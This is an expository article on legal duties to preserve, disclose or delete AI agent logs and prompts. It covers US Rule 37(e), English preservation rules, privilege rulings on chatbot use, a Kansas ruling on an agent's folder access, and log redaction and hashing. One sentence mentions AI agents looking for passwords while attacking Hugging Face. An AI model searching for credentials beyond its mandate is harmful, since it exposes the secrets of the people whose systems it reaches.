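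Rule 37(e), which Shell may invoke over the missing prompts in Equilon, limits what a federal judge can do about lost electronic evidence. The duty to keep evidence can begin well before anyone files a lawsuit. A party must take reasonable steps to meet it, but under the rule's official notes those steps needn't be perfect, and judges should consider the party's resources. If other evidence can replace the lost information, the rule allows no sanction. If not, and the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". The judge may impose the harshest penalties, which include losing the case, only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the information, so even gross negligence isn't enough.

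Reasonable steps to preserve AI records may include changing the software's settings. K&L Gates, one of the two firms sanctioned in *Lacey*, warns in its *Litigation Minute* (2026) that telling employees not to delete anything may achieve little if the supplier's system keeps deleting logs automatically. The firm also expects courts to find harm more readily when AI records are lost, because those records may show how someone reached a decision when the final document doesn't.

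Whether other evidence can replace the lost information could matter a great deal in the OpenAI case. A sample of the conversations OpenAI kept could largely replace the deleted ones if the two groups were alike, but not if people who used ChatGPT to read paywalled articles were more likely to delete their chats. In May 2025, Wang thought it was too early to decide whether the deletions had biased the sample.

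### A log that expires after 30 days

Suppose the law firm whose agent missed one of 300 supplier contracts ran that review on March 2, using software that deletes each log after 30 days. The log of the review would be deleted on April 1.

| What happens | Did the firm have a duty to keep the log? | Likely result under Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|---|
| The client first complains on June 10 | No, unless the firm had already found the mistake and expected a claim | No sanction |
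| The client threatens to sue on March 20, and the firm turns off deletion on March 23 | Yes | The log survives |
| The client threatens to sue on March 20; a partner tells staff to keep everything, but nobody changes the software | Yes | Measures to repair any harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss |
| The same, but the partner knows about the April 1 deadline and lets it pass because the log looks bad | Yes | The judge could tell the jury to presume that the log was unfavourable |

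Rule 37(e) doesn't punish a firm for choosing a short retention period in good faith before any dispute. That choice may still hurt the firm in the first row, because a log kept for 180 days would have been available in June and might have shown that the client never supplied the contract.

In the third row, the firm could try to replace the log with other evidence. The associate may have saved his two-line instruction in an email, and the document store may have its own record of which contracts the agent opened. If the client can get its answers from these records, the judge has little harm to remedy.

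Rule 37(e) applies only in federal courts, and clients bring most malpractice claims in state courts. New York's state courts can let a jury draw an unfavourable inference even when a party destroyed evidence only through negligence, so the partner in the third row would be at greater risk there.

### The English duty

In England, the duty to preserve documents begins as soon as litigation is contemplated, and solicitors must tell their clients about it. The fuller rules for the Business and Property Courts, set out in Lewis Silkin's *The duty to preserve documents* (2026), require parties to suspend relevant document deletion, notify relevant current and former employees in writing, and take reasonable steps to stop third parties from deleting documents held on the parties' behalf. English rules define a document as anything in which information is recorded, which includes prompts, outputs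 and system logs.

When the loss of documents causes prejudice, English courts have ordered the party responsible to pay costs, drawn adverse inferences and, in serious cases, struck out the claim or defence. Unlike Rule 37(e), English law has no fixed requirement of intent for an adverse inference. In Provimi v Stour Bay (2022), a company permanently deleted potentially relevant documents under its retention policy because an in-house lawyer from another legal system had misunderstood what to keep. A company could easily lose agent logs the same way if its lawyer doesn't know they exist. As of August 2026, the law firm Lewis Silkin knew of no English ruling on preserving AI records.

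### What a complete log can cost its keeper

A firm that still has a log when the dispute begins must usually hand over the relevant parts, even if they hurt its case. The log of the contract review might show that the agent had marked the missing contract "unclear" and that nobody followed up. The firm's other logs might show that the same search tool had dropped results for another client in January. The client could then argue that the firm knew about the fault and kept using the tool.

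The copyright litigation also shows that logs can help the company that keeps them. Microsoft told the court that 59,545 of the 8.2 million Copilot conversations it had handed over, or about 0.7%, shared at least 16 words with the plaintiffs' news content, according to *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Microsoft couldn't have calculated this figure without logs, and it uses the figure to argue that copying was rare.

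Reading logs costs far more than storing them. Suppose a client asks for all 400 agent runs on its affairs, and a lawyer needs half an hour per run to remove other clients' secrets and privileged passages. At $100 an hour, that would cost $20,000, compared with the $7,560 the client underpaid in the tax example. A judge can limit a request that is out of proportion to the dispute, but the firm also has to pay to argue for that limit.

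### Heppner, Warner and Morgan

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for legal advice. Work-product protection covers material prepared for litigation. Neither normally covers the log of an agent preparing a tax return. These protections matter when someone in a dispute asks an AI system for help, and federal courts reached different results in three rulings on this in early 2026.

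Bradley Heppner, a company executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Anthropic's Claude to prepare about 31 documents on his possible defence. He already had lawyers, but they hadn't told him to use it. The FBI seized the documents when it arrested him. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read them. According to Rakoff's *Memorandum* (2026), attorney-client privilege didn't apply because Claude isn't a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy let it disclose users' data to others. He cited Stein's order in the OpenAI case for the view that users have no substantial privacy interest in their conversations with AI.

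Rakoff also found that Heppner hadn't used Claude to get legal advice, though he thought this was a closer question. If Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use it, Claude might have counted as their agent. Work-product protection failed because the lawyers hadn't requested the documents and the documents didn't reveal the lawyers' strategy.

On February 10, the same day Rakoff ruled from the bench, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan, Anthony Patti, reached the opposite result on work product in Warner v. Gilbarco. Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer for discrimination and had been representing herself since her relationship with her lawyer broke down, according to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*. The company asked for everything about her use of AI in the case. Patti refused because the request came too late and sought her private analysis of the case, according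 to The Employer Handbook's *The Civil Case That Brings Some Sanity to the AI Privilege Debate*. Patti, who called AI programs "tools, not persons", also ruled that using ChatGPT didn't forfeit work-product protection, because a party forfeits it by disclosing material to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one.

Morgan v. V2X, decided in Colorado on March 30, also involved a discrimination claim by someone without a lawyer. V2X wanted to know which AI tool Archie Morgan was using, because he appeared to have given it the company's confidential documents. In *Order*, Dominguez Braswell (2026) agreed with Patti that a litigant's own AI-assisted preparation can be protected work product. But she made Morgan name any tool he had used on confidential material, because he hadn't shown how the name would reveal his strategy.

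The rulings differ on whether work-product protection belongs to the party or only to the party's lawyer. Dominguez Braswell relied on the civil rule, which protects material prepared "by or for" a party. She distinguished Heppner's case because it was criminal and he had acted apart from his lawyers, while Morgan represented himself. The rulings also differ on confidentiality. Rakoff thought Heppner gave it up by accepting the provider's terms, whereas Dominguez Braswell compared AI to email, which also passes through other companies' systems.

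Dominguez Braswell has the better argument on civil work product because the text of the rule supports her. Even Heppner's result on that point surprised one commentator, in McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026). But none of the three rulings settles the question for a professional who has a lawyer in a civil case. Suppose the accountant in the tax case receives an angry letter and asks a chatbot whether she was negligent. She could rely on the civil rule, but her opponent would reply that she acted without her lawyer, as Heppner did. She would be safer asking the lawyer first and using AI only at the lawyer's direction, under a contract that keeps her prompts confidential.

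### Airbnb v. Tillman

A confidentiality dispute in Kansas involved an actual agent, OpenAI's Codex. Alan Tillman, who is defending himself against a trademark claim by Airbnb, kept the case files in a folder on his computer's D: drive. They included marketing data, settlement agreements and an expert's report that Airbnb had marked confidential. He gave Codex permission to use the folder for work on the case.

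Under the protective order, anyone who "intends to submit" confidential material to an AI tool must "first certify in writing" that the material will be secure, that unauthorised people can't see it and that the party can delete it. Tillman did not certify this. He told Airbnb's lawyers, "Nothing has been uploaded," because the files had stayed on his own drive.

On December 2, 2026, Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that giving the AI agent access to the files counted as submitting them. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Wieland barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material, set December deadlines for moving it where his AI tools could not access it, and ordered him to pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for the sanctions motion. She refused to ban him from using AI elsewhere in the case or to strike his filings.

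The ruling makes technical sense because Codex can open files on a user's computer but normally sends the text to a model on OpenAI's servers. Tillman had also admitted that AI examined the expert's report, so the ruling is weaker authority for a case where an agent could open a folder but never did.

Four kinds of record could have shown what happened to Airbnb's files:

- Dated folder permissions would show which files Codex could open, and from when.
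- Its log of tool calls would show which ones it did open.
- Copies of its requests to the model would show what text left the computer.
- OpenAI's deletion records would show whether any copies remained.

On Wieland's reading, Tillman would have breached the order even if the second record had shown that Codex opened only one file. But Airbnb could have learned from that record whether its settlement agreements were exposed, and it might have helped Tillman argue for a milder remedy. He could keep the first three records himself, though a Business account probably wouldn't give him OpenAI's compliance logs. He had no access to the fourth, and told Airbnb that he could not "independently certify" what happened in the provider's retention and backup systems.

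A law firm could make the same mistake by letting an agent search a folder that contains an opponent's confidential documents. Under the clause that Dominguez Braswell wrote in Morgan, the firm would need a contract that bars the AI provider from training on the material, lets the provider share it only where essential to the service, and allows the firm to have it deleted. The firm would also have to keep written proof of those terms. If the protective order requires the firm to delete the opponent's material when the case ends, the firm must also delete any passages copied into its own log, which a full trace may contain.

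### The case for short retention

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. It also lets people demand deletion, with an exception for data needed for legal claims. A firm that expects a particular dispute can rely on that exception more easily than one that keeps every conversation for 15 years in case somebody sues.

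Professionals also owe their clients confidentiality, and one archive of agent logs may contain material from every client. The logs can also contain passwords, which OpenAI's agents looked for when they attacked Hugging Face. Nobody can steal or demand a log that the firm has deleted. K&L Gates advises organisations that they may not need to keep exploratory prompts and drafts that don't inform a business decision.

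Keeping everything may also push staff to use personal accounts, where the firm has no log. Lewis Silkin points out that an employer's preservation duty often won't cover AI records from unapproved tools unless the records are on devices the employer controls.

These are good reasons not to keep every word, but they don't justify deleting the whole log. A record that the manager approved version a41f at 11:30 contains little that a hacker would want. The firm can also protect the sensitive parts, though some methods work better against hackers than against court-ordered disclosure.

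| Safeguard | What it does before a dispute | What remains of it after a court order |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls | Keep out hackers and curious staff | Little; the firm must retrieve the log itself |
| A separate store for each client | Limits the damage from a leak | It helps confine a request to one client, but the firm must still produce relevant entries |
| Redaction at the time of production | Nothing | It works if the judge accepts it, but the judge can order the full text |
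| Redaction before storage | Removes secrets that nobody needs | All of it, because the firm no longer has the text |
| Hashes in place of content | Avoid a second copy of each document | All of it for the log, but the firm must produce the original if it has it and it is relevant |

Wang accepted the removal of identifying details as a safeguard. According to MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI*, the newspapers later complained that OpenAI had redacted too much, including the addresses of their own web pages. If a firm redacts its own logs, it should keep the originals until the dispute is over so that a judge can check them.

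Hashing and redaction before storage give the best protection against a court order because they leave the firm with less to hand over, but also with less evidence of its own. A firm must adopt these methods before it expects a claim, because replacing the text of a log with hashes after the client has threatened to sue destroys evidence.

A plain hash is not enough to protect short or predictable text. A US Social Security number has nine digits, so there are at most a billion possibilities, and a modern graphics card can hash them all within seconds to find the match. The firm can prevent this by adding a long secret value, stored elsewhere, to each number before hashing it. But a court could also order the firm to hand over the secret value, so it is often better to leave such sensitive numbers out of the log.
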